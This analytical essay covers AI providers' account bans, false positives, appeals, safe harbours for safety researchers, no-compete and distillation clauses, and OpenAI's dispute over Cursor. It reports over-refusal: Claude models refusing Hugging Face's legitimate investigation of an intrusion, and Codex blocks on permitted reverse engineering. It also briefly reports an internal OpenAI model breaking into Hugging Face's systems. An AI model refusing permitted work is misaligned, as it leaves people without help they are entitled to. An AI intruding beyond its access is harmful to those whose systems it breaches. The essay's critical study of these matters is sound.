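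The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 infers in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) that the great majority of people who appealed were developers and heavy users, since they had taken the trouble to write. That doesn't follow, because a reseller with angry customers also has a reason to appeal and can send the same text for every account. The article's individual stories are more useful, though they come from the users themselves. One person reported losing an account 15 minutes after registering, before sending any messages. Anthropic might have made an error or matched the person's payment card to a known fraud, but the user had no way to find out.

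Anthropic's totals also leave out the reasons for the bans and the split between consumers and API customers. They count each banned account once, whether it belongs to one consumer or to an API customer, which may be a firm with thousands of users. The company's separate report under EU law doesn't provide these details, because it covers only some parts of Claude.ai.

### An accurate detector that is usually wrong

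Even a good detector can flag more innocent accounts than abusive ones when abuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 1 million accounts, and 5,000 of them are abusive. Its detector catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

Abusive accounts flagged: 5,000 × 0.95 = 4,750

Innocent accounts flagged: 995,000 × 0.01 = 9,950

Innocent share of all flagged accounts: 9,950 ÷ 14,700 = about 68%

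The detector wrongly flags only 1% of innocent users, yet two out of three flagged accounts are innocent. This happens because the base rate, the proportion of all accounts that are abusive, is low. In this example there are 199 innocent accounts for every abusive one, so even a small error rate among the innocent produces many false flags.

Catching more abusers would hardly reduce the share of flagged accounts that are innocent, which would still be 67% if the detector caught all 5,000. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce that share to 17%. The provider could get a similar result from human reviewers who cleared 90% of the innocent accounts and confirmed 95% of the abusive ones, but at ten minutes per account, 14,700 reviews would take 2,450 hours. A provider that automatically bans every flagged account and waits for appeals saves most of that time, but it also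 bans 9,950 people who did nothing wrong.

The right procedure depends on how common abuse is among the accounts being checked. If 500,000 of a million new sign-ups were fake, the same detector would flag 480,000 accounts, only about 1% of them wrongly. Automatic bans make sense in that case, but much less sense for customers who have paid for years, among whom abuse is presumably rarer.

An average false-positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for particular groups. Most people never ask a model to reverse-engineer a program, but security researchers and hobbyists who want to repair their own devices do so every day, so a filter that wrongly blocks these requests affects them far more than the average user.

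### The television that cost a researcher an account

In autumn 2026, a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything made it easy to have an AI agent extract and study the software inside a device. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) describes people installing new operating systems on their smart TVs and reviving gadgets their manufacturers had abandoned.

A security researcher known online as log4j used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a 2025 Samsung television. 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) reports that OpenAI closed the researcher's account for "cyber abuse" on 23 October, two days after log4j published a write-up of the work. The researcher also lost about $500 in credit. log4j insisted that the work was done locally on the researcher's own device and never involved looking for vulnerabilities or writing exploits.

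Others had similar trouble. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first report to 12 October, when a user said OpenAI had banned their four-year-old account after they tried to use the new tool with Codex. On 2 November another developer reported a "cyber abuse" warning after asking Codex to check their own code for security problems.

An OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, explained the blocks in replies to critics on social media on 26 October. He called them "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", said that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and promised a fix. On 3 November, 11 days after the ban, OpenAI restored log4j's account and apologised by email for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. The email did not mention reverse engineering or any change of policy. A week later, according to VPNLab.io,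 OpenAI had still not said how many accounts it had closed in this way or whether it would restore the others.

Gogineni's account is plausible. Extracting a television's software is the first step both in removing its advertisements and in finding a flaw that lets an attacker take over other people's televisions. A classifier given only the early requests has too little information to distinguish these aims reliably.

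Koebler suspects instead that large AI companies are protecting large device makers from their own customers. The apology counts against this, at least for OpenAI, since a company trying to suppress reverse engineering had no need to reinstate the field's best-known practitioner. Koebler also mentions the closure of Decomp.wtf, a service for reverse engineering games, but VPNLab.io found that its author had shut it down after other hobbyists objected. Matt Brown, a penetration tester, offers the simpler explanation that the companies set their filters strictly because they are under pressure not to help criminals. Every block he had seen fell into the "cyber" category.

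Claude users complained of refusals, but VPNLab.io found no reports of Anthropic banning users for reverse engineering. Hugging Face also met refusals when it tried to use two Claude models to investigate a break-in to its systems by an internal OpenAI model. The Claude models refused many of the requests, 新智元 reports, because their safeguards treated the records of an attack as an attack. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and used it to reconstruct about 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

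### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions in June

OpenAI had also suspended accounts by mistake a few months earlier, apparently for reasons unrelated to the users' requests. "An issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended," OpenAI announced on its status page. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) dates the incident to 5 June and gives its length as two hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI said it had restored access and emailed the people affected. It did not say in its notices how many accounts were suspended or what the fault was.

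Some users were locked out for longer than an afternoon. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, rvarella reported getting a ban email on 5 June and then an automated rejection of the appeal. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that an error had closed some accounts and suggested appealing again. When rvarella couldn't find a way to do so, support staff replied that the responsible team had reviewed the account, that the ban would stand, and that they could give no further information. They also provided a form for requesting a copy of the data.

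OpenAI may have been right about this user, even if it closed other accounts by accident on the same day. But OpenAI did not tell rvarella of any specific act, so rvarella could only deny the whole accusation.

A company that admits a mistake doesn't always restore the account, either. A user in another thread, titled *Account Deactivated*, said OpenAI had admitted the ban was a mistake and promised to lift it, but never did. VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) reports that, after complaints in late June, one subscriber got an account back with an apology about a week later, but OpenAI had moved it to the free plan.

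On 25 June, a billing fault led OpenAI to wrongly cancel a small number of subscriptions, which took about ten hours to put right, according to its *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026). A customer who suddenly lost paid features might easily have mistaken this for enforcement.

### The unconfirmed closures of November

On 7 November 2026, users began to report another wave of OpenAI account closures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes the reports as unverified. The reports covered free API accounts, shared team accounts and individual subscriptions costing $200 a month. Most of the users said they had received no email beforehand.

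OpenAI's support account told users to appeal through the link in their ban email or an online form, and said it couldn't discuss individual accounts in public. 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) found that by 8 November the company had not announced the bans, explained them or said how many there were. It is therefore unclear whether they came from one wave of enforcement or a technical fault, or were unrelated bans that people noticed at the same time.

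Individual reports collected by VPNLab.io suggest several causes. One subscriber lost an account despite belonging to OpenAI's access programme for security specialists and protecting the login with a physical key. The subscriber suspected that the cause was using a VPN, a service that can make a user appear to be in another country, but VPNLab.io stresses that nobody has confirmed this. Another user said OpenAI had alleged a link to a previously banned account, although the user had never had a second account.

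Several people said OpenAI rejected their appeals within minutes. One user, whose detailed second appeal was rejected in about a minute, wrote, "That's too fast for anyone to have read it." If the reported times are accurate, an automated system probably made the decision, possibly using the same signals that had led to the ban.

### Four failures that need different remedies

People who lose accounts tend to complain about everything at once, but a remedy for one failure may do nothing for another.

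An error occurs when the provider applies a clear rule to the wrong person. By Gogineni's account, log4j's ban was such an error, because OpenAI had no rule against reverse engineering. The remedy is a quick review by a person who can look at the context, followed by full restoration, including credit and the original plan. The provider should then look for everyone else the same classifier flagged for the same kind of work. Otherwise the correction will help only people who appeal or attract attention.

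Better review achieves little when a rule is vague, because the reviewer doesn't know what the rule means either. One of the common grounds OpenAI lists for closing an account is "Other inappropriate or illegal content". "Illegal" at least refers to the law, but a novelist writing a violent scene can't know what a reviewer will find "inappropriate". Worked examples would help more than longer definitions. In the reverse-engineering case, OpenAI could state that users may extract the software from a device they own, and give an example of a request that crosses into attacking other people's devices.

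Enforcement is inconsistent when a provider treats similar cases differently. A user in a June thread, also called *Account Deactivated*, complained that well-known people had got their accounts back while ordinary subscribers with the same problem had not. The evidence for this is weak, because a reinstatement is more likely to be reported when the person is famous. But log4j's case became a public controversy before OpenAI reversed its decision, which gives the suspicion some support. OpenAI could test it by having a second group of reviewers judge a sample of closed cases, with names and follower counts removed, and comparing their decisions with the originals.

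Rules can also be inconsistent over time. Brown complained that the large companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model", and he is buying hardware to run models himself. He recently used a model to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. A dated public list of safeguard changes would let someone like him check whether a new refusal comes from a rule change or a fault.

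Failing to explain a ban is a separate problem from banning someone by mistake, since an unexplained ban may be correct. In the forum thread *ChatGPT Pro account deactivated during second month of subscription without specific explanation*, a user listed the possible causes: a misreading of terms used in defensive security, a false positive, a billing problem or some other fault. Each would need a different reply, but without a reason, the user could only deny them all and ask for a person to look. The remedy is to notify users which rule, dates and part of the account were involved, and whether a person made the decision.

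### Explaining a ban without helping abusers

Providers can reasonably reply that a detailed explanation teaches abusers how to avoid the next ban. A fraudster told that 12 accounts shared a payment card would use a different card for each account. If a provider disclosed that a classifier reacts after 30 suspicious requests in a day, an attacker would send fewer.

As with Apple's terminations of developer accounts, this justifies withholding how a violation was detected, but not which rule the user allegedly broke or what conduct broke it. A notice to log4j might have read: "On 21 and 22 October, requests about a television's firmware broke our rule on cyber abuse. An automated system made this decision." A malware author would learn almost nothing from this, since he already knows what he asked for and when, but an honest user could reply that the television was his own.

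Anthropic and OpenAI already give partial reasons for blocked requests through the refusal categories and error codes their APIs return. An attacker can collect hundreds of these in an afternoon, so including the same category in a ban notice seems unlikely to create a new danger.

Someone who runs 50 accounts could compare even partial explanations and work out which behaviour the provider detected in each, though they can already learn a good deal from which accounts stay open. A provider could reduce the risk by giving fuller reasons to long-standing customers with verified identities, and only a general category to day-old accounts. The hardest cases to explain are ones like the alleged link to a banned account, where the evidence and the detection method are nearly the same thing.

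An independent reviewer could help with these cases by examining the evidence without showing it to the user. Social media already has independent review. Appeals Centre Europe, a private body certified under EU law, hears disputes about platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, and decides whether the platform followed its own policies. Users pay nothing. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that in the year to March 2026 it saw the disputed material in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. Most of these concerned individual posts.

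The centre overturned 35% of the account suspensions it could examine, but it could examine fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. Platforms mostly failed to hand over the material. They sometimes said they couldn't find it or sent only the text of the user's profile. The centre then ruled for the user by default, but that decision doesn't bind the platform.

Neither percentage measures how often platforms are wrong in general, because people bring the disputes they expect to win. The same caution applies to the European Commission's report that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed internally. That rate is about three times Anthropic's latest, but most moderation decisions matter much less than a ban, and a platform risks little by restoring a post.

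Even so, reviewers who saw the evidence disagreed with a sizeable minority of account suspensions, which suggests that the companies' own checks miss mistakes. For such a review to work, an AI provider would have to supply the relevant conversations and the customer would have to consent. The review would also need to be faster, because a firm whose product has stopped working might not last two months. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, whereas log4j got the account back in 11.

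### A safe harbour for safety research

Researchers who test AI models for dangerous behaviour have to deliberately do what the rules forbid. Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a chatbot gives teenagers worse advice about self-harm in Swahili than in English. She writes 500 prompts in the voice of a troubled 15-year-old. After she has sent 200 of them, a classifier flags her and the provider closes her account. The ban is understandable, but it stops a study that could have protected children.

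*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two commitments to people who evaluate and red-team their systems in good faith. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Companies could let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, and give those who still lost access an independent review.

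The legal promise would bind only the company that made it, so a public prosecutor or an injured third party could still take legal action. To be protected, researchers would have to avoid harming real users and give the company a reasonable time to fix a problem before publishing it. Calling it research would not protect someone who posted a working method for extracting malware on the day they discovered it.

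The student needs protection against a ban more than protection against a lawsuit, because the provider can end her study without going to court. A promise not to sue still has some value, since a letter from a large company's lawyers can be enough to make a student or a small charity drop a project.

Vetting researchers in advance would largely address the objection that criminals would call themselves researchers, because a university can confirm that a study exists and who is responsible for it. But vetting also favours people with institutional backing, as the trusted-access programmes do. Independent researchers would need some other body to vouch for them, or would have to rely on a review after they are banned.

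Companies have adopted the idea only in part. By 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all had programmes for reporting security flaws, some of which included promises not to sue. These promises are better suited to research on security flaws, such as a way to read other customers' data, than to research on a model's answers, such as a finding that it gives bad advice in Swahili. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other businesses, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat such research on their own systems as authorised.

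The usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic still require researchers to get permission before they test a model's safeguards. Permission gives a researcher some protection, but the company whose model is being tested decides who gets it. Under the 2024 proposal, an outside body could make that decision, and the student could begin her study without asking the provider for permission.

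## Clauses that forbid building competing products

A no-compete clause forbids customers from using a service or its outputs to build a rival product or model. OpenAI lists its clause alongside bans on breaking its usage policies and bypassing its safeguards, and can suspend a customer for breaching any of them. But a rival product can take sales from OpenAI without endangering anyone, so safety can only partly justify the clause.

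### Copying, training and competing

Providers use up to three separate bans. A ban on copying prohibits customers from extracting a model's weights or working out how the provider built it. A ban on training prohibits them from using the model's answers to train another model. A ban on competing products can apply even to a developer who trains no model.

OpenAI's agreement with business customers forbids using outputs to develop "artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". This wording comes from the May 2025 edition, and ConductAtlas dates the current edition to 1 January 2026. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also forbid developing models that compete with its services. Google's earlier *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) were stricter and forbade using the services they covered to develop any machine learning model.

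Anthropic bans more than either company does. Its clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products*, forbids customers to build "a competing product or service", including a competing model, without Anthropic's express approval. ConductAtlas notes that the contract doesn't define "competing".

xAI's business terms have become narrower in one way and broader in another. Under an earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service*, customers could not help develop any product "similar to or competitive with any Service". xAI's business contracts are now in the name of SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, omit that ban from the main agreement, which also incorporates a separate acceptable use policy. But they forbid using outputs to train any AI system, competing or not, unless the customer's order form allows it.

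| Contract | Copying the model | Training on outputs | Competing products |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Banned | Banned for competing models, with exceptions | No general ban |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Banned | Banned for competing models without approval | Banned without approval |
| Google's Gemini API, April 2025 | Banned | Banned for competing models | No general ban |
| SpaceXSI, October 2026 | Banned through a confidentiality clause | Banned for all AI systems unless the order form allows it | No ban in the main agreement |

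### A coding assistant, an email sorter and a safety test

Suppose a firm trains no models and sells a coding assistant that sends every request to a provider's model. It would comply with OpenAI's and Google's clauses, which concern rival models, and with SpaceXSI's main agreement. The assistant could count as a competing product under Anthropic's clause, because Anthropic sells its own coding agent, Claude Code. Companies openly sell coding assistants that run on Claude, so Anthropic approves or tolerates at least some of them. A firm without written approval would be relying on that tolerance.

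The assistant's customers may face another no-compete clause. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, and its *Enterprise Terms of Service* forbid using the service or its output to build competing products or to train AI models without written approval. Read literally, the training restriction could stop a retailer from asking Devin to write a program that trains a model to forecast sales.

OpenAI's 2023 business terms expressly allowed customers to use its models' output to train models that classify or organise data, provided they did not distribute or sell them. An insurer could, for example, use a large OpenAI model to label 50,000 customer emails as complaints, claims or questions, then use the labels to train a small model that sorts new emails on its own computers. If the insurer sold the sorter to other insurers, it would fall outside the 2023 exception and would have to argue that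 the sorter didn't compete with OpenAI. The May 2025 agreement still provides for a "Permitted Exception".

That argument should succeed, but the word "compete" leaves some doubt because a general model can also sort emails. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's and Google's clauses. SpaceXSI's wording is clearer and stricter, since the insurer would need permission in its order form even if it never sold the sorter.

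The third product is a safety-evaluation tool that sends test questions to several companies' models and scores the answers for dangerous advice. If people score the answers, no model is trained, so the tool would probably not breach any of the training bans, though its maker might still need permission to test the models' safeguards. Scoring thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so the maker might train a small model to do it, using answers from the models it tests. SpaceXSI would forbid that without permission. Under OpenAI's 2023 terms, the maker could use the scoring model in its own work but would lose the exception if it sold the model to a hospital. OpenAI also offers developers a content filter, so it could call the scoring model a competitor. Such a clause could therefore obstruct a product that makes AI safer, even if the provider defends the clause on safety grounds.

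### How distillation works

The main safety concern behind these clauses is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A developer might send the teacher 100,000 programming problems, save its solutions, and train the student to produce the same text.

The student predicts each solution one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one). For every token, the training software calculates a loss, which is larger when the student thought the teacher's choice unlikely:

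Loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

If the student gave the right token a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.30. Raising that probability to 80% reduces the loss to 0.22. The software adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average loss over millions of tokens. The developer never sees the teacher's weights, so a ban on extracting them wouldn't prevent distillation. The student mainly learns the skills that the developer's questions drew out of the teacher, rather than becoming an exact copy.

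The safety argument is that a student model may gain the teacher model's abilities without its safeguards. A student trained on Claude's answers, for example, doesn't acquire Anthropic's separate classifiers, account monitoring or identity checks. Someone who downloads the student can then run it without a provider monitoring its use.

The teacher model's refusals are less certain to disappear. A student model trained only on programming solutions gets no examples of the teacher declining to write malware. If the developer leaves refusals in the training data, the student may learn to refuse too. The developer can also add its own limits, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

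The design of the safeguards therefore supports the argument, but there is less evidence about the resulting harm. Providers have reported attempts at distillation, including in Anthropic's threat reports, but an attempt is not evidence of how the finished student model will respond to a dangerous request. Researchers could test this by giving the same requests to the teacher, the student, and a similar model that never learned from the teacher's outputs. They would need the third model for comparison because the student might have been just as dangerous without distillation.

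None of this applies to a coding assistant that only competes with Claude Code. Its requests still go through the provider's servers, where the same classifiers check them and the provider can close the account. If the firm hides its users' identities or resells access carelessly, it creates a risk, but so would a recipe app that did the same. A rule on identifying users would address the risk from both apps.

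### The case for protecting investment

The best commercial defence of these clauses is that copying lets a rival benefit from research it didn't pay for. Suppose a provider spends $500 million developing a model. A rival spends $2 million on that model's outputs and $8 million on training its own model, which is nearly as good at programming. The rival can charge much less because it has only $10 million to recover. Customers gain from the lower price at first, but investors may decline to fund the next $500 million model if they expect someone to copy it within months.

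This is a good reason to restrict large-scale distillation by rivals, but a poor one to stop the insurer from sorting emails with a small model that takes little business from the provider. The restriction is also awkward for AI companies because they trained their own models on text that other people had paid to produce. They can reply that learning from millions of sources differs from copying one competitor, but a newspaper whose archive they used may disagree.

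The defence is even weaker for a ban on competing products. The developer of a coding assistant pays the model's provider for every request, so the provider earns more as use of the assistant grows. But the provider has one practical argument for the broad ban. The developer might save two years of the model's answers, use them to train its own model, and then stop using the provider's. The provider can't see what happens on the developer's computers, but it can see a competing product, so banning the product means it doesn't have to prove the training took place.

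That would make enforcement easier, but it would also penalise firms that never intend to train a model. A provider could instead require large customers to declare any training on outputs and let an auditor check. OpenAI and Google have no general ban on competing products, which suggests that a provider can sustain its business without one.

### Terms that make a challenge harder

A developer who thinks a no-compete clause illegally suppresses competition has to challenge it under the rest of the contract. In an August 2026 study, Newman and Sawicki examined the terms of 86 products for provisions on copyright, disputes and changes to the contract, but they did not count no-compete clauses. They chose the products by combining a venture capital firm's list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites with a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to follow, then making exclusions.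 Their assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025.

| Term | Share of the 86 products |
|---|---|
| One side can change the terms without the other's consent | 96.5% |
| No compensation for certain kinds of loss | 96.5% |
| User must cover some claims against the provider | 87.2% |
| Fixed or capped damages | 83.7% |
| Disputes go to arbitration | 54.7% |
| No class actions | 51.2% |

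Some results favoured users. About two-thirds of the contracts gave users whatever copyright existed in the outputs, and arbitration clauses were less common than in an earlier study of other online contracts, which found them in 66%. However, 85% gave the provider a licence to material that users submitted, often for any business purpose. Newman and Sawicki worry that providers could use authors' own work to replace them.

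They left out cloud services such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, and business products that rely on private contracts, so their percentages describe publicly posted terms better than negotiated API agreements. Still, the business contracts of OpenAI and SpaceXSI contain many of the same terms. OpenAI requires arbitration. SpaceXSI sends disputes to courts in Wichita County, Texas, rules out class actions and juries, and bars claims after two years and a day. American antitrust law normally allows four years to sue for damages, so a developer who discovered the harm late could lose about half that time if a court enforced the term.

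OpenAI's limits on damages are also lopsided. If it wrongly decides that a customer is building a rival model and cuts off access, the customer generally can't claim lost profits. If a customer breaches the no-compete clause, however, OpenAI can claim its own lost profits. That claim is still capped at 12 months' fees unless the breach amounts to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and a deliberate breach might qualify.

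Newman and Sawicki argue that terms like these harm markets by blocking lawsuits. Private plaintiffs bring most American antitrust cases, and public agencies have limited money and changing priorities. They give the example of Character AI, Inflection AI and Adept AI, startups that made deals with Google, Microsoft and Amazon respectively and soon stopped developing general-purpose models. The startups were unlikely to sue over deals they had agreed to. Their users might have sued, but all three startups' terms required arbitration and ruled out class actions.

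The example isn't conclusive. Users could try to sue the large companies instead, and a startup's arbitration clause might not protect a buyer that never signed it. Newman and Sawicki's point about how the law develops is stronger. Arbitrators usually decide cases in private, so other developers can't learn from the results, and legislators may never hear of a problem that a public judgment would have exposed.

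Newman and Sawicki doubt that clearer notices would help, citing research that found disclosure rules often fail and can even harm the people they are meant to protect. They want legislators to void some one-sided terms and consider penalties for companies that keep using them, especially when companies combine several such terms. A bill from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley would void arbitration clauses and class-action bans for one new kind of claim over the misuse of data, but Newman and Sawicki want legislators to cover other terms too, such as low limits on damages.

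Penalties matter because people may obey a term that no court would enforce. California has voided no-compete clauses in employment contracts since 1872, yet employers kept using them and workers kept feeling bound by them. A small developer could likewise abandon a lawful product because of an AI company's clause. The comparison has limits, since an employee may have to leave a profession for a year, while a developer can often buy another company's model. Switching helps less, however, if every good model comes with a similar clause.

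### When rivals detect copying together

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies began sharing information in April 2026 to detect distillation attempts that break their terms. They shared it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. Their main concern was Chinese competitors.

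Providers that share information can find patterns that none of them would see alone. A group might split 300,000 questions evenly across 100 accounts at each of three providers, so that each account sends only 1,000. If the providers compare server addresses, payment details and the wording of the questions, they may discover that one group controls all 300 accounts. They could use the same methods against criminals who move from one provider to another with stolen keys.

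Cooperation between these companies raises an antitrust difficulty because they sell similar products and would all benefit from keeping out a new rival. American law restricts agreements between competitors not to deal with another business. If one provider warns the others that a set of accounts is sending identical questions, and each investigates and makes its own decision, the cooperation resembles banks exchanging information about fraud. It looks much more like a boycott if they agree on whom to block or which products count as competing.

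Mistakes would also do more harm. A university that sends 200,000 systematic questions to compare how models treat patients of different races could look like a distiller. One provider's false positive would interrupt the study, but the study could end if other providers acted on a shared warning without checking it. The companies could reduce both dangers by sharing only technical evidence, not prices or customers' product plans, and by letting an accused customer see the allegation and reply to each provider.

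### A clause for safety alone

A provider concerned only with safety would not need the word "compete". Its clause could read:

> Customers may not extract the model's weights. They may not use its outputs to train a model that has any of the dangerous capabilities on our published list, unless an independent tester finds that the new model's safeguards are at least as effective as ours. Otherwise, customers may train models on its outputs and build products that compete with ours.

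The coding assistant, the email sorter and the scoring model would all comply. A powerful student model that learned programming from the teacher might not, because a model that writes good software can often find weaknesses in other people's software. Its developer would have to pay for a test. The list would also need to specify what level of skill counts as dangerous, or every coding model would need a test.

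This clause would be stricter than most current ones in one respect. A criminal group that distils a model for its own attacks and never sells it doesn't obviously compete with anyone, and neither does a government agency that builds a private surveillance tool. Both could create the danger that providers describe, but a clause about competition might not cover them, leaving the provider to rely on its other rules.

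The tester needs to be independent because a provider that judged its rivals' safeguards would have a reason to fail them. A provider that also wanted to protect its investment could add a separate clause that covers only rival general-purpose models and expires perhaps a year after the teacher model's release.

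## Cutting off rivals and dependent businesses

A provider can stop supplying a rival without proving that it broke a no-compete clause, even if the rival is one of its best customers. The provider can cancel the contract, decline to renew it or hold back its newest model.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, ran largely on Anthropic's models when Anthropic launched a direct rival, Claude Code, in February 2025. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites estimates from the research firm CB Insights that, a year later, Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools and together held over 70% of it. Anthropic earned money whenever Cursor's users sent requests to Claude, but it lost potential Claude Code subscribers to Cursor.

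More providers may end up in this position. Brookings cites Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton, who argues that if models become interchangeable, competition will reduce profits from model access and providers will have to sell applications to pay for their data centres. In February 2026, Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and share prices fell at Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell specialised software and services to those professions.

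Brookings worries that a company that supplies its rivals can make those rivals' products worse. It still doesn't want to keep providers out of these markets, since they may make better products than anyone else.

### When cutting off a rival pays

Suppose a provider makes a profit of $4 a month on each user of a rival's coding app and $12 a month on each subscriber to its own. The rival has a million users, so cutting it off costs the provider $4 million a month. If 500,000 of those users switch to the provider's app, it earns $6 million a month from them and comes out ahead. If only 200,000 switch, it earns $2.4 million and is worse off.

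Share of users who must switch for the cut-off to pay = $4 ÷ $12 = one third

If the rival can switch to an equally good model, few of its users will have a reason to leave. The provider may also lose business from other developers who fear the same treatment. But it might accept a year of losses if it expects the rival to collapse.

A provider can also weaken a rival without cutting it off. It can give its own app each new model three months early, which gives customers time to notice the difference. It can also squeeze the rival's margin. If it charges $18 per user for access to the model and sells its own app for $20, a rival that matches that price has $2 per user left for staff, servers and marketing. The provider can also slow its responses to the rival or lower the rival's request limits, and a developer may find either hard to distinguish from ordinary congestion.

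Safety requirements can exclude small firms even when the provider doesn't intend it. A compulsory security audit costing $60,000 a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a firm that earns $300,000, but only 0.02% of the revenue of one that earns $300 million. Suddenly withdrawing access does more damage to a business than refusing it at the start, because the firm may have already hired staff and made promises to customers that depend on it.

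### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares. Cursor had by then used OpenAI's models for nearly four years. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's, so the purchase put Grok and a leading coding tool under one owner. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, notes that Cursor and SpaceX's AI business had released Grok 4.5 together in July. The purchase closed on 14 August.

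Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives OpenAI's reasons. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Both businesses now belonged to SpaceX, and OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to the terms.

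OpenAI relied on a change-of-control clause, which lets one side cancel a contract when the other gets a new owner. The clause gave OpenAI a limited time to act, so if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it might have lost the right to cancel on this ground. This helps explain why it acted before accusing Cursor of anything.

The proposed shutoff date was 12 November, 76 days after the notice. OpenAI said this was the latest date the contract allowed. Until then Cursor would keep the models it already had, but it would not get the next one, Astra. OpenAI said that more capable AI brought "a new level of accountability" for making sure customers used Astra within its terms. It did not name a particular danger, such as cyberattacks, that offering Astra in Cursor would increase.

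The more specific concern was distillation. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, notes that Musk had acknowledged xAI's use of OpenAI's outputs to train Grok. Cursor produces many such outputs as its users write, debug and review code, and SpaceX could have used them to train Grok again. IDC points out that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misuse. It also expects the withdrawal to strengthen OpenAI's Codex by removing a leading alternative for people who want to program with OpenAI's models.

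Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Most users could have carried on with Claude, Gemini or Grok if that figure is right, though Truell had a reason to make the loss sound small. The figure also doesn't show how many customers relied on OpenAI's models. A company whose programmers used one for one task in 20 might still have cancelled Cursor over that task. Nor could the figure measure demand for Astra, which Cursor didn't have. Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition* reported that Truell, by then a SpaceX executive, said that the companies were talking and that Cursor had long treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure.

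Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models inside Cursor. OpenAI told them to supply their own API key, install its Codex extension or connect through another company's service, such as Amazon Bedrock. An API key would have worked for chat and for agents running on the programmer's own computer, but not for autocomplete, automatic model selection or cloud agents.

Anthropic responded differently to the purchase. Hours after OpenAI's notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to a report carried by Euronext. Anthropic also competes with Grok, but it has a partnership with SpaceX that gives it access to computing power. IDC considers the partnership a plausible reason for Anthropic's decision.

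OpenAI never carried out the shutoff. It extended the 12 November deadline and announced a new agreement on 2 December. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the editor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week, now offered the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened the protections on how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies had made it possible. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (Dunya News, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026).

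The reports don't describe the new protections. OpenAI may have got real controls on distillation that it could not have got without threatening to leave. It may also have got a better price, or decided it wanted Cursor's customers back.

### Windsurf, Claude subscriptions and WhatsApp

In a similar case in 2025, Anthropic had cut off most direct access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Windsurf's chief executive said it had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to give it to lasting customers. Brookings points out that Anthropic was trying to sell Claude Code to the same programmers at the time. OpenAI's deal then collapsed, Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf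 got its access back.

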